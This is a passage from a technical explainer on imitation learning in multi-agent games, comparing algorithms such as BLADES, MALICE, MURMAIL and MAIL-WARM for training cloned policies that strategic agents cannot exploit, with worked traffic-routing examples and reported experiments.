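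Poor results in a negotiation do not by themselves show exploitation. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) had models bargain over supply contracts, and they reached agreement in 98 to 99 per cent of cases. But they took about three rounds, while rational bargainers would have needed one or two. After losses from delay, the models kept about two-thirds of the possible gains from trade, compared with at least 93 per cent for the rational benchmark. A firm with such losses might suspect that its counterparty had exploited it, even if both sides had only been slow to agree.

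### How common and how costly

| Case | Did the other party act for gain? | Was the situation outside the training data? | Was the policy learned from demonstrations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot contests | Yes, by design | Yes | No |
| Go | Yes, by design | Probably | No |
| Diplomacy clone | Yes, by design | Unknown | Yes |
| Cut-ins in front of Waymo cars | Unknown | Probably not | Unknown |
| Pedestrians and the test vehicle | Partly | Does not apply | No |
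| False traffic | Sometimes | Unknown | Unknown |
| Project Vend | Partly | Unknown | Partly |
| Magentic Marketplace | No, researchers wrote the manipulations | Unknown | Partly |

When researchers train an opponent against a fixed policy, they usually find one that beats it. This shows that exploitable policies are common among those tested, but not how often anyone exploits deployed policies. Researchers choose which policies to attack, and failed attacks are less likely to be published.

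Only the Waymo recordings allow even a rough estimate of how often exploitation occurs. Of the 706 cut-ins in front of Waymo cars, 68.0 per cent had a gap under 10 metres, compared with 51.8 per cent of those in front of human-driven cars. If the whole difference were due to drivers taking advantage of the Waymo cars, it would amount to about 114 cut-ins, but the true number could be much smaller.

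The measured effects in actual use are small. Waymo cars slowed by a median of 2.4 km/h after a cut-in, about 1 km/h more than human-driven cars did, and the vending machines lost an amount of money that a small office could absorb. The target lost most of its games in Go and some of the robot contests, but the opponent in those contests could practise at length against copies of the target that did not adapt. A road user or customer rarely has that opportunity, though a large haulier with the app on every van might have something close to it.

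There is little evidence on policies learned purely from demonstrations. Outside small gridworlds and games designed for testing, it comes mainly from the two Diplomacy clones, and neither experiment shows whether the exploiter needed to reach positions missing from the records. A direct test would train equally strong opponents against an expert and its clone, then measure how much of each opponent's gain came from states missing from the demonstrations. The experiment with SearchBot and its clone came close to this test, but running SearchBot took too much computation.

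## Training on the expert's answers under every possible deviation

No driver caused a queue at the village bridge while the company was recording, so its records contain none. The company can cause one in a simulator, and Tang and colleagues base two training methods on this idea. BLADES simulates every deviation by every agent and collects the expert's recommendations in the states that follow. MALICE simulates the same deviations but takes the expert's answers from existing records, so it works only if those states already occur in those records.

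### BLADES

The name stands for "Bend Learner, Aggregate Datasets of Expert Suggestions". DAgger asks the expert about states that the learner reaches when everyone obeys. BLADES also asks about states that the learner reaches when someone doesn't:

1. Train a first learner σ⁽¹⁾ on the demonstrations by behaviour cloning.
2. In round n, go through each agent i and each deviation φᵢ. Simulate plays in which agent i uses φᵢ and everyone else follows the current learner σ⁽ⁿ⁾.
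3. Ask the expert for its recommendation in every state that these plays reach.
4. For each deviation, average the disagreement between learner and expert over the states reached. The largest of these averages is the loss for the round.
5. Choose the next learner σ⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ to have a low total loss over all rounds so far.
6. After N rounds, keep the learner that does best in validation.

Written out, the loss of a candidate policy σ is

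ℓ_BLADES(σ, σ̂) = max_i max_{φᵢ ∈ Φᵢ} E_{s ∼ d^{π_{σ̂,φᵢ}}} [ ℓ(σ_E(s), σ(s)) ],

where σ̂ is the learner that ran in the simulator. The inner ℓ measures disagreement in a single state. It can be the total variation distance, which is the amount of probability one would have to move to turn the learner's recommendations into the expert's, or any convex function that is at least as large.

In the ten-step example, the clone sends the tractor up the side road, while the old app would have sent it over the bridge. If the lorry driver turns off, the two disagree completely in nine of the ten steps, so their average disagreement is 0.9, compared with 0 if everyone obeys. The maximum over deviations is then at least 0.9, and the next learner can lower it only by sending the tractor over the bridge, which makes the detour unprofitable. An average over a million deviations would give this detour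 almost no weight, so the learner could ignore it.

Step 6 needs more care than the published algorithm suggests. Records of play without deviations can't be used to identify the best learner, because the first clone may already match them perfectly. The validation data must also contain simulated deviations and the expert's answers to them.

### MALICE

MALICE ("Multi-agent Aggregation of Losses to Imitate Cached Experts") extends ALICE, which reweights recorded states to match how often the learner reaches them. It follows the same rounds as BLADES but replaces the questions with weights:

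ℓ_MALICE(σ, D_E, σ̂) = max_i max_{φᵢ ∈ Φᵢ} E_{s ∼ d^{π_{σ_E}}} [ (d^{π_{σ̂,φᵢ}}(s) / d^{π_{σ_E}}(s)) · ℓ(σ_E(s), σ(s)) ],

where D_E stands for the demonstrations. Suppose that the village makes up 1 per cent of the recorded steps, and that a lorry driver who turns off spends 90 per cent of the time there. Under that deviation, each village record counts 90 times. A learner that is wrong in a tenth of the village steps and right everywhere else has a cloning error of only 0.001, but its MALICE loss is at least 0.09.

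If the records cover every state, the two losses are equal, because the expert's state distribution cancels out of the MALICE formula. The methods then differ only in where the expert's answers come from.

### Why a maximum is still easy to minimise

Every local minimum of a convex loss is a global minimum, so a training method that keeps moving downhill will not get stuck. Taking the maximum loss over all deviations preserves convexity. Suppose two policies have worst-case losses L and L′. Under any single deviation, a half-and-half mixture of the policies disagrees with the expert by at most the average of their two disagreements, which is at most (L + L′)/2. This holds for every deviation, so the mixture's worst-case loss is also at most (L + L′)/2.

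The argument works because the states come from σ̂, the current round's learner, and stay fixed while the company compares candidates. If they came from the candidate, each change to the policy would also change the states used in the comparison.

The difficulty is that the next learner will face different states, since deviations lead to different places once the learner changes. Tang and colleagues handle this with a *no-regret* online learning method. "Regret" here has nothing to do with what agents gain by deviating. It compares the learners' average loss over the rounds with that of the best single policy in hindsight. A no-regret method guarantees that

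(1/N) Σ_n ℓ(σ⁽ⁿ⁾, σ⁽ⁿ⁾) ≤ min_σ (1/N) Σ_n ℓ(σ, σ⁽ⁿ⁾) + κ_N,

where κ_N goes to zero as the number of rounds grows, typically in proportion to 1/√N. One such method chooses the policy with the lowest total loss so far, plus a penalty that stops it from swinging back and forth between rounds.

If the learner can represent the expert exactly, the minimum on the right is zero, because the expert never disagrees with itself. The average on the left is then at most κ_N, so at least one of the N learners has a loss of κ_N or less. That loss is measured on the states that deviators reach when playing against that same learner, so it is the loss the company wants to control. If the learner can't represent the expert exactly, some loss may remain however long training continues.

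The loss is convex in the recommendation probabilities but usually not in the weights of a neural network, so the guarantee may not hold when the policy is a network. Tang and colleagues say that the algorithms also work for agents with separate policies if the learner may choose only independent policies. The convexity argument needs to be changed in that case, because a mixture of "both dare" and "both swerve" correlates the two drivers and so isn't an independent policy. If the expert's policies are also independent, the company could train on the sum of each agent's own errors, which is convex and at least as large as the joint error.

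### Why the company need not know what drivers want

Both losses compare only recommendations, with no reward term, and do so under every deviation in the class. If the class is complete, it includes the deviation that benefits the drivers most under their true preferences. The drawback is that training also covers many deviations that no driver would want to make.

The guarantee depends on rewards through recoverability, u, which is the most that one wrong joint action can change an agent's future reward. Tang and colleagues note that one can define u for the worst reward function in a class, so the company doesn't have to know the true reward function.

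An alternative is to infer the drivers' rewards from the records and then compute an equilibrium. Tang and colleagues show how this can fail in the one-shot game of Theorem 4.2, where each player earns 1 for matching on the first action and 2 for matching on the second. Suppose the expert always recommends the first action to both players. The records would fit rewards of 1 for either match equally well. Under those rewards, both players choosing at random is an equilibrium. Under the true rewards, random recommendations earn each player 0.75 on average, but a player who switches to always choosing the second action earns 1 on average.

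### The guarantee

Suppose training ends with a loss of ε, so that the learner's average disagreement with the expert is at most ε under every deviation. The proof for joint cloning then works without the factor 1/β, because ε already measures the error in the states that deviators reach. The same ε bounds the value term, because obedience is one of the deviations in the class. For both algorithms, therefore,

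R_Φ(σ) − R_Φ(σ_E) ≤ O(εuH).

| Method | What it needs | Where it measures the error ε | Regret gap, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint cloning | Records of every state | In the states that the expert visits | εuH/β |
| MALICE | Records of every state and a simulator | In the states reached under the worst deviation | εuH |
| BLADES | A queryable expert and a simulator | In the states reached under the worst deviation | εuH |

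The missing factor 1/β makes the new methods look better than they are, because ε has a different meaning in the first row. In the earlier game, with H = 100, β = 0.01 and u = 22, a clone with an error of 0.0001 let player 1 gain 10 more than against the expert. The same clone has a MALICE loss of 0.005, because a deviator always reaches the rare state s₁, spends one step in 100 there, and meets a learner that is wrong half the time. The bound is 22 for cloning and 11 for MALICE. The clone is equally exploitable in both cases, but MALICE measures the error in the states where a deviator would exploit it, and so trains the learner to remove it.

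Tang and colleagues also prove that no better bound in terms of ε is possible, apart from constants. Their example has a single agent, who chooses between a good and a bad path at the first step. The learner shifts a probability of εH from the good path to the bad one, whose value is lower by about u − 1. The first state accounts for only one of the H steps, so the average error is ε, but the loss is ε(u − 1)H. With ε = 0.0001 and the numbers above, the loss is 0.21, while the upper bound is of order 0.22. With one agent the regret gap equals the value gap, so the example doesn't show that strategic agents add any difficulty.

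All these bounds start from a given ε and leave open how many records or questions it takes to reach it.

### A million deviations for ten states

A deviation assigns an action to every pair of a state and a recommended action, so agent i has |Aᵢ|^(|S| · |Aᵢ|) possible deviations. With 10 states and 2 actions per agent, there are 20 such pairs and 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 deviations per agent. If BLADES runs for 100 rounds and simulates ten plays per deviation in each round, a two-agent game of this size requires about 2.1 billion plays.

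Tang and colleagues call the algorithms efficient because a no-regret method needs few rounds, but each round includes this enumeration. They describe the algorithms as idealised and leave practical versions to future work. The paper has no experiments, so it doesn't show how either method performs with real data.

The expert's workload is much smaller. There are only ten states, so ten questions are enough if the expert reports its probabilities and always gives the same answer in the same state. The company could then ask all ten at the start and skip the simulations. Simulating deviations helps to choose questions only when there are too many states to ask about, and then there are also too many deviations to enumerate. With 100 states and two actions, each agent has about 10⁶⁰ deviations.

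An algorithm can find the worst deviation without listing the others by treating the disagreement between the learner and the expert as the deviating agent's only reward. The agent's best policy against the current learner is then the deviation with the largest loss, and ordinary planning methods can find it. With 20 pairs, two actions and ten steps, planning backwards from the last step takes 400 evaluations instead of a million simulations. Some no-regret methods need only this one deviation per agent in each round.

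The shortcut suits MALICE because its records already show where the learner and the expert disagree. With BLADES, the company doesn't know whether they disagree in states it hasn't asked the expert about, and more efficient successors have to search for those states.

### When the records are thin

MALICE's bound avoids the factor 1/β, but rare states still cause problems because they can get very large weights. Suppose the company has 10,000 recorded plays of ten steps each, and only ten of the 100,000 steps are in the village. The lorry driver's detour gives each of these ten records a weight of 0.9/0.0001 = 9,000. Together they make up nine-tenths of the weighted data for that deviation, and a single unusual record can change the loss by 0.09. The theorem also assumes that the company knows the weights exactly, whereas Spencer and colleagues' bound for ALICE includes a term for errors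 in the weights.

If no record comes from the village, the true weight there is infinite. In practice the program may give no warning, because it sums losses only over states in the records. The clone agrees with the expert at the junction, so the program computes its loss under the detour as 0.

The company can check for this by averaging the weights over the records, using its records and simulator, without any answers from the expert. Under any deviation, the average should be 1. Here it is 0.1, because the deviator spends nine-tenths of the time in unrecorded states. If the average is far below 1, the company needs BLADES or some other source of information.

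### How far to trust an expert's hypothetical answers

Freihaut and colleagues point out that methods that query an expert have better guarantees but fit fewer real situations, because such an expert may not be available. If the navigation company can still run the old app, it can feed in a simulated queue and record the app's recommendation, provided the input includes anything the app would have remembered. Some programs are too slow for this. SearchBot, the Diplomacy program, takes at least a minute per turn, so one machine could process at most 1,440 queries a day.

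Human experts are harder to query. Spencer and colleagues write that querying them during training is impractical in many settings, because they have to respond quickly with controls whose effects they don't see. For example, a driver might have to label the right steering angle for a car that doesn't respond to her steering. A traffic controller who recommends routes could take more time, but might never have dealt with a lorry in the village and would have to imagine it.

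Tang and colleagues assume that every answer is correct. If the answers differ from what the expert would really do by an average of η in the states that some deviation reaches, the learner's error relative to the real expert is up to ε + η, and the regret gap is of order (ε + η)uH. With H = 10, u = 4.5 and one answer in 20 wrong, that is 2.25 even if the learner copies every answer perfectly, compared with the 4.5 that the lorry driver gained from the original clone. Asking the controller again helps against slips of attention, but not if the controller misjudges the situation in the same way each time.

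The company has to ask more questions if the expert randomises. To estimate a probability of 1/3 to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence, it needs about 340 answers in the same state, unless the expert can state the probability directly. People who give 340 answers in a row may also randomise differently than they would on the job.

An expert may answer sincerely but act differently when the time comes. The controller might say that she would hold up the lorry, then let it through when she sees the queue behind it. This matters less than one might expect, because the proof uses the expert only as a source of answers. The learner's regret is therefore close to that of the policy she describes. If that policy would deter the detour, so will the learner, even if she would have relented. The reverse case is worse. If she would have blocked the lorry but says she would wave it through, drivers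 can exploit the learner in a way they could never exploit her. The company can't tell which case it is in without knowing what the drivers gain.

### Smaller classes of deviations

Both theorems hold for any class of deviations that includes obedience, as long as one measures regret over the same class. The company can therefore reduce the work by simulating fewer deviations, but it gets a weaker guarantee.

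The set of deviations could include only those that ignore the recommendation and depend on the state alone. With ten states and two actions, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of these. But the guarantee then doesn't cover a driver who reacts to the recommendation, such as one who infers from being sent to the ring road that the tunnel may be full.

Another option is to limit how many of the 20 pairs a deviation may change. With at most one change there are 21 deviations, including obedience, and with at most two there are 211. In the game of Theorem 4.3, player 1 gains only by disobeying in both s₀ and s₁. If only one change is allowed, the flawed copy therefore has a regret of 0, although its true regret is H − 2. BLADES would still correct this copy, because a single change in s₀ leads to s₁, where the algorithm queries the expert. With the one-change limit, BLADES could miss a state that takes two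 changes to reach, such as a lane that a lorry can enter only after turning off the main road.

With a smaller class of deviations, Theorem 4.1 also no longer applies, because it needs the complete class to show that equal regret under every reward function implies equal value. In the extreme case where obedience is the only "deviation", every policy has a regret of 0, so equal regret does not imply equal value. This matters little for BLADES and MALICE, because their training loss always includes the obedient case and so limits the value gap directly.

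The company might also remove detours that are slower on empty roads than the recommended route in the worst traffic, as long as drivers care only about time. It can't safely remove every deviation that didn't benefit drivers under the old app, because the lorry driver's detour is one of them.

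## Searching for the deviations that need an expert's answer

BLADES simulates every deviation in every round, and the number of deviations grows exponentially with the number of states. Most of this work is unnecessary, because a learner's Nash gap depends only on the deviation that gains the most against it. An algorithm only needs to find that deviation, or another that exposes the same mistakes, and ask the expert about the states it leads to. Freihaut and colleagues proposed two algorithms that do this, MAIL-BRO and MURMAIL, in *Learning Equilibria from Data*. Later in 2025, *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* introduced a third, MAIL-WARM.

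All three train a separate policy for each agent and assume that the expert plays a Nash equilibrium in which agents act independently. Their guarantees therefore don't cover a mediator that correlates its recommendations, as Ana and Ben's app did. Their main results are for two players with opposed rewards.

### Asking for the best response

MAIL-BRO (Multi-Agent Imitation Learning with Best Response Oracle) relies on an *oracle*, a procedure that takes one player's policy and returns a best response to it. Each round has four steps:

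1. Ask the oracle for a best response to each player's current policy.
2. Simulate each policy against its best response and pick one state from the play at random, with later states less likely because of the discount factor.
3. Ask the expert which action it would take there in the learner's place.
4. Shift the learner's probabilities in that state towards the expert's answer.

At the end, the algorithm picks one of the rounds at random and returns the policies from that round.

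Step 4 multiplies the learner's probability μ(a | s) of each action by exp(−η g(a)) and rescales the results to sum to 1. The step size is η, and g(a) is μ(a | s) − 1 for the action that the expert chose and μ(a | s) for the others. Suppose the learner sends the tractor over the bridge or up the side road with probability 1/2 each, and the expert answers "bridge". With η = 0.2, the probability of the bridge rises to 0.55. The steps are small because an expert that randomises may give a different answer next time.

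The search covers the deviations that matter because the best response to a policy determines its Nash gap. A mistake in a state that the best response never visits does not currently increase the gap. If a later change to the learner's policy makes that state attractive to a deviator, the oracle will return a deviation that visits it.

Like BLADES, MAIL-BRO keeps the states fixed within a round and relies on a no-regret method across rounds. Let D be the average, over K rounds, of the squared disagreement Σ_a (μ_E(a | s) − μ(a | s))² in the states that the best responses reach, where μ_E is the expert's policy. The average gain from exploiting one player's policy, compared with the expert's, is then at most

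√( |A| · D ) / (1−γ)².

The published bound has 1−γ in the denominator instead of (1−γ)². This appears to be a slip, because one wrong action can reduce the return by up to 2/(1−γ) and play effectively lasts 1/(1−γ) steps. Correcting it raises the power of the horizon in the query counts but leaves the power of ε unchanged.

The no-regret method makes D shrink in proportion to 1/√K. The gain depends on the square root of D, so it shrinks in proportion to 1/K^(1/4). Reaching a Nash gap of ε therefore takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ rounds, each using one expert answer per player. Freihaut and colleagues suggest that a tighter analysis of the squared loss might improve this. If D shrank in proportion to 1/K, for instance, 1/ε² rounds would be enough.

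The oracle is a strong assumption, because finding a best response normally requires the deviator's reward function, which an imitator lacks. A company that had such an oracle might not need an expert. For example, in fictitious play, a classic method for one-shot zero-sum games, each player repeatedly chooses a best response to the opponent's average past behaviour, and these averages converge to an equilibrium.

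### Training an opponent to find disagreement

MURMAIL (Maximum Uncertainty Response Multi-Agent Imitation Learning) does not use the oracle. In each round, it fixes one player's policy to the learner's current one and trains the other player, the opponent, by reinforcement learning. The opponent's reward in each state is the squared disagreement between learner and expert, so it learns to steer play towards states where the two disagree most. The algorithm then picks a state from a game against this opponent, asks the expert about it and updates the learner as MAIL-BRO does. It also does all this with the players' roles reversed.

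A perfectly trained opponent finds at least as much disagreement as any other opponent, including the best response under the true rewards. If it finds little, no deviator can gain much. MURMAIL therefore works without the drivers' rewards, as BLADES does.

The algorithm can't observe the disagreement directly, because it doesn't know the expert's probabilities. It estimates the disagreement by asking the expert for two independent answers, A and A′, in the same state:

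1[A = A′] − 2μ(A | s) + Σ_a μ(a | s)²,

where the first term is 1 if the answers match and 0 otherwise. On average, this equals the squared disagreement. In the ten-step example, the expert always sends the tractor over the bridge and the copy never does, so the estimate is 1 − 0 + 1 = 2, the largest possible value. If the copy also always chose the bridge, it would be 1 − 2 + 1 = 0.

These estimates require many expert answers. Training the opponent takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ steps, each with two expert answers. The algorithm repeats this training in each of about 1/ε⁴ rounds, so the total number of expert answers is on the order of 1/ε⁸.

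Freihaut and colleagues suggest ways to save work in practice. The opponent can start from its policy in the previous round, since the learner has changed only a little. The algorithm can reuse answers from the opponent's training to update the learner, although the proof does not cover this. A company with records can start from a clone, so that the opponent concentrates on states outside the records.

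### Exploring before imitating

MURMAIL is slow because it has to train a new opponent whenever the learner changes. MAIL-WARM explores only once, before there is a learner. It can do this because, as in the bound for cloning, the only errors that matter are the learner's errors in states that a deviator reaches when playing *against the expert*. The learner affects those states only through the choice of deviation, so preparing for every deviation against the expert is enough.

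The algorithm works as follows:

1. Hold player 2 to the expert's policy. For each state s and step h, train player 1 with a reward of 1 for being in s at step h and 0 otherwise. Keep all the policies that player 1 tries during this training.
2. Play N games in which player 1 uses a policy picked at random from this collection and player 2 follows the expert. Record the expert's actions.
3. Repeat both steps with the roles reversed.
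4. Clone each player's policy from the games in which the expert played that role.

The last step is ordinary behaviour cloning, which works here because the data include deviations. With enough training in step 1, the data give good coverage of every state that a deviator can reach with probability at least δ. No deviation makes a state–action pair at such a state more than 2|S||A|H times as frequent as in the data. This bound replaces the concentrability coefficient, which can be infinite when the data come from equilibrium play. States that no deviator can reach with probability δ may be missing from the data, but they add little to what anyone can gain by deviating, and the algorithm sets δ low enough that this gain can be ignored.

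In the three-state game where cloning failed, player 2 never enters the third state when both players follow the expert. In the warm-up, player 2 gets a reward for going there, even though the move loses against the expert under the true rewards. The expert then has to demonstrate its safe action there, and the clone learns it.

### Comparing the number of queries

The table gives the published orders of growth, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and H stands for 1/(1−γ) in the discounted results. The entry for cloning is the number of recorded plays.

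| Method | Data for a Nash gap of order ε | A tenfold gain in precision multiplies this by | What it needs besides the expert's actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | H⁴ S A C_max² / ε² | 100 | Records that cover profitable deviations |
| MAIL-BRO | H⁴ S A² / ε⁴ | 10,000 | A simulator and a best-response oracle |
| MURMAIL | H¹² S⁴ A⁵ / ε⁸ | 100 million | A simulator |
| MAIL-WARM | H⁷ S³ A³ / ε² | 100 | A simulator |

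MAIL-WARM's bound grows more slowly than MAIL-BRO's as ε shrinks, but it is the smaller of the two only when ε is very small. For a game with 100 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, ε must be below about 0.016. At ε = 1, MAIL-WARM's bound is 640 trillion expert answers, while MAIL-BRO's is 160 billion, even after the correction to the horizon.

The count for MAIL-WARM also leaves out the warm-up, in which the expert has to move at every step while the other player learns to reach each state. The warm-up takes on the order of H⁸S⁴A²/ε expert moves. This grows more slowly than 1/ε² as ε shrinks, so the 1/ε² rate still holds in the limit. But in the same game, the warm-up needs about 250 times as many moves as the main phase at ε = 1, and it remains larger until ε drops below 0.004.

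The bound on the number of plays is smaller for cloning than for MAIL-WARM whenever C_max is below about HSA, which is 4,000 here. A company whose records are broad enough to meet that condition has little reason to explore.

As with BLADES, a company can skip the search if the expert accepts any state as input and there are few enough states to ask about them all. If the expert's policy is the same at every step, asking about every state takes on the order of H⁴SA/ε² answers, or 4 million in the example, far fewer than any of the three algorithms need. Exploration is still useful when the company can question the expert only during play.

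For n players, Freihaut and colleagues sketch versions of MAIL-BRO and MURMAIL in which the number of queries grows by a factor of n². They contrast this with methods whose complexity grows exponentially with the number of players. But the number of states may itself grow exponentially with the number of players, as it does when each state records the position of every car.

### Why the rate cannot fall below 1/ε²

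The proof uses a two-player game with only one state, the version of Matching Pennies from the lower bound for fixed data. Each answer from the expert is one sampled action, so it reveals no more about the unknown payoff than one record of that game did, and the learner again needs about 1/ε² answers. The learner cannot reduce this number by choosing its questions, because there is only one state to ask about.

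The argument works only if the expert randomises and reveals only the action it picks, not the probability of each action. The lower bound also doesn't show how the number of queries must grow with the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon, and Freihaut and colleagues leave open the best possible dependence on these.

### Tests in small games

*Learning Equilibria from Data* tests MURMAIL against cloning. The main experiment uses a seven-state version of the gateway game, with three actions per player and γ = 0.9. Freihaut and colleagues varied how often the expert visits the gateway by mixing two equilibria, one that goes through it and one that avoids it. They averaged the results over 1,000 runs.

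In the seven-state game, MURMAIL reduced the Nash gap even when the expert never visited the gateway, while cloning failed. Cloning could reach a low Nash gap with less data than MURMAIL if the expert did visit it. Cloning was also faster in a randomly generated ten-state game, where play is equally likely to start in any state, so the records cover them all. These results agree with the theory, but the seven-state game comes from the proof that cloning fails, so they don't show how often a gap in the records matters in other games.

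The 3 × 3 grid race, which has 72 states, is a less contrived test. Cloning's Nash gap had stayed roughly constant there, but the gaps of MURMAIL and MAIL-WARM fell as the expert answered more queries, whether the expert played one equilibrium or a mixture. Freihaut and colleagues report that MAIL-WARM needed significantly fewer answers than MURMAIL. They repeated each test ten times.

The experiment also shows how pessimistic the bounds are. For a game of this size with ten steps and ε = 1, MURMAIL's bound is more than 10²² answers, which nobody could collect, yet the algorithm made visible progress. The method with the lower bound did better in the experiment, but the bounds can't be used to estimate how many answers a company would need. Neither paper tested MAIL-BRO.

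### Exploring by features

MAIL-WARM solves a separate training problem for every state and step, which is impossible in a large game. In their 2026 paper on linear Markov games, Viano and colleagues replace these with one exploration run for each player. Their algorithm is called LSVI-UCB-ZERO-BC, after the exploration method it adapts. It holds one player to the expert's policy and gives the other a reward for producing features that the data so far lack:

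√( φ(s, a)ᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ(s, a) ),

where φ(s, a) is the feature vector of a state and action, and Λ is the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over all the pairs that this player has produced. If every pair has its own feature, a pair that has come up m times earns 1/√(1 + m). The reward is 1 for a new pair, 0.5 after three visits and 0.1 after 99. If the village bridge shares its features with other one-lane bridges, visits to those also lower the reward for going to the village. The explorer therefore moves on to situations of a different kind. The algorithm records the expert's actions along the way and clones them afterwards.

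The number of expert queries is of order

H⁷ d⁴ / ε²,

where d is the number of features, leaving out logarithms and a bound on the size of the game's parameters. The number of states does not appear. If every state–action pair has its own feature, d equals |S||A| and the bound is |S||A| times higher than MAIL-WARM's, so the method helps only if a few features can describe many states. The approach also extends to discounted games without a fixed horizon, which Freihaut and colleagues had left open for MAIL-WARM.

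In the grid race, the algorithm reduced the Nash gap with both feature sets on which cloning had failed, the 288 separate features and the 80 based on things like the direction of the goal and the opponent. It learned faster with 80 features, as the theory predicts. The bound falls by a factor of (288/80)⁴, or about 168, though the experiment doesn't test that figure.

### Whether the features can represent the expert

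The guarantee requires more than a linear game. It also requires that policies of the form

π(a | s) ∝ exp( η φ(s, a)ᵀ θ )

can come arbitrarily close to the expert's policy as η grows, where θ is a vector of weights that can differ from step to step. Such a policy gives each action a linear score and favours the actions with high scores.

This assumption can fail even when the features describe the game perfectly. In the Matching Pennies example, the expert chooses its first action with probability 0.44. Against an opponent in equilibrium, both actions earn the same on average, so a description of the game could give them identical features. Every policy of the required form would then choose each action half the time, however much data was available. To represent the expert's policy, the features have to distinguish the two actions.

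Viano and colleagues consider the assumption weak but acknowledge that it excludes some equilibria. The algorithm can still run in those cases, but without the guarantee. They suggest building on recent single-agent work that does not need the assumption.

### Tests with neural networks

In most large games, nobody can write down suitable features, so the deep-learning version, DQN-Explore-BC, takes them from the last layer of a neural network that it trains to predict future exploration rewards. As the network changes, the algorithm recalculates the features of all its past data. The theorem does not cover this version.

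Viano and colleagues tested it on noughts and crosses and on Connect4. The experts were programs that play both games perfectly. In noughts and crosses, DQN-Explore-BC brought the Nash gap close to zero, but cloning with a neural network did not. Connect4 is too large to compute the Nash gap exactly, so they measured how often the learner won as the first player. A perfect first player can always force a win, so an exact copy of the expert would win every game.

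| Opponent in Connect4 | DQN-Explore-BC wins | Cloning wins |
|---|---|---|
| Built to lead the learner into unfamiliar positions | 21% | 0% |
| Perfect program with a little randomness | 32% | 0% |
| Same program, medium randomness | 81% | 21% |
| Same program, most randomness | 97% | 54% |

The improvement over cloning is large at every level, but the opponent that targets unfamiliar positions still avoided defeat in 79 per cent of its games against the interactive learner. The tests used three random seeds, and Viano and colleagues say that tuning the networks could improve the results.

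They also asked whether a company could skip the exploration rewards and have one player act at random. On a 5 × 5 grid, random play did slightly better than DQN-Explore. It did much worse in a chain game where the expert's crucial answer comes only after a particular sequence of moves. A player acting at random completes that sequence about once in 128 attempts. The lorry driver's detour starts with a single wrong turn, so a random driver would soon find it. But a random driver would need about a million attempts to find a detour that requires 20 specific choices between two roads.

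### What the expert has to do

In all these experiments, the expert was a program that had computed its policy from known rewards. It could answer immediately in any position, and it was playing an equilibrium. Few companies have an expert like this, and a company that does could often deploy it directly instead of training a copy.

The equilibrium assumption is easier to relax. If the expert is exploitable, the same proofs still bound the learner's Nash gap, but the bound increases by the expert's own Nash gap.

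The algorithms also differ in what the expert has to do. In MAIL-BRO and MURMAIL, the learner makes the moves and the expert only comments on them, which is hard for a human. In MAIL-WARM and the linear method, the expert plays one side, so its actions determine what happens next. This is more natural for a person, who can see the effects of her actions.

During exploration, though, a human expert's opponent would behave oddly, seeking out whatever the data lack instead of trying to win or save time. The guarantees assume that the expert's policy stays fixed, but a person might adapt to such an opponent or stop taking the games seriously. The workload would also be a problem. The Connect4 test used 30,000 rounds of exploration. If each round is a full game with up to 21 moves by the expert, that is up to 630,000 moves, which would take a person up to 1,750 hours at ten seconds a move.

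For the navigation company, the old app can serve as the expert if it still runs. The simulator would need to let one driver at a time roam freely while the old app's policy guides everyone else. Real traffic has too many joint positions for MAIL-WARM's list of states, so the company would have to rely on features or a neural network. Viano and colleagues propose, as future work, a version that starts from existing records and explores only where they are sparse. This would suit the company because its records already cover the main roads, so the expert would need to answer only about places like the village.

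## Training against simulated exploiters when no expert can be asked

Suppose the company has shut down the old app and can no longer find out what the app would have recommended after the lorry left its route. The company can still simulate a lorry driver who looks for beneficial detours, and adjust the learner until the driver finds none. This requires a simulator to predict where a detour leads and a reward function to measure whether the driver benefits from it.

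In the ten-step example, if the learner sends the tractor over the bridge with probability p at each step, the lorry driver gains 4.5 − 9p by turning off. The flawed copy has p = 0. A simulated driver would soon find the detour, and the learner could remove the gain by raising p to 1/2. The learner's regret would then be zero, although the old app would have sent the tractor over the bridge every time.

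The difference matters if the reward is slightly wrong. If a clear village road is worth 1.2 a step to the driver instead of 1, the driver gains 0.9 at p = 1/2 but loses 4.5 under the old app's answer. A learner that copies the expert's answer also copies this safety margin, whereas training against an exploiter provides no signal to change the policy further once the exploiter stops gaining.

### Where the simulator and the reward come from

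In games, the rules supply both the simulator and the reward. A navigation company has to build its own traffic simulator, and an exploiter may find detours that benefit it only because the simulator is wrong. For the reward, the company could measure journey times or use the records to infer what drivers want.

Inference usually starts from the assumption that the expert's play was an equilibrium. A reward function r is *feasible* if no agent could have gained by departing from that play, so that for every agent i and every other policy πᵢ′,

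Jᵢ(π^E; r) ≥ Jᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ^E; r).

Many reward functions pass this test, including one that gives every agent zero reward everywhere. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) characterises the set of feasible rewards for experts that play a Nash equilibrium without randomising, and shows that observing a single equilibrium is not enough to construct an expressive set of feasible rewards.

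Let x be the lorry driver's reward per step in the village when the tractor takes the side road, and y the reward when the tractor takes the bridge. If the old app would have used the bridge, equilibrium requires 0.5 + 9y ≤ 5, so y is at most 0.5 and x can be anything. If the app would have used the side road, x is at most 0.5 and y can be anything. The records don't show which route the app would have used, so they rule out only the case where x and y both exceed 0.5.

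A company that settles on x = y = 0.4 will simulate a driver who never turns off, so the flawed copy will pass every test. Training against all feasible rewards at once is safer, but it again means choosing the tractor's road at random, which is safe with two roads but not with four.

Outside information can narrow the set. A model of route choice like the one in Google Maps estimates how drivers trade time against other things on roads they already use, and the company could apply those estimates to the village. They will be accurate only to the extent that the village resembles those roads.

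### Taking turns, and keeping old opponents

In the simplest scheme, the company alternates between training an exploiter against the frozen learner and training the learner against the frozen exploiter. In rock-paper-scissors, this process never settles. If the learner plays rock, the exploiter learns to play paper, the learner switches to scissors, the exploiter switches to rock, and so on. Each new version beats the opponent it was trained against but is as exploitable as the version before it.

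*Policy-space response oracles* (PSRO) avoid this by keeping the old policies. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, describe the method as a loop:

1. Keep a set of policies for each player, and estimate by simulation what each combination of them earns.
2. Treat the choice among these policies as a small one-shot game, and solve it. The solution gives each policy a weight.
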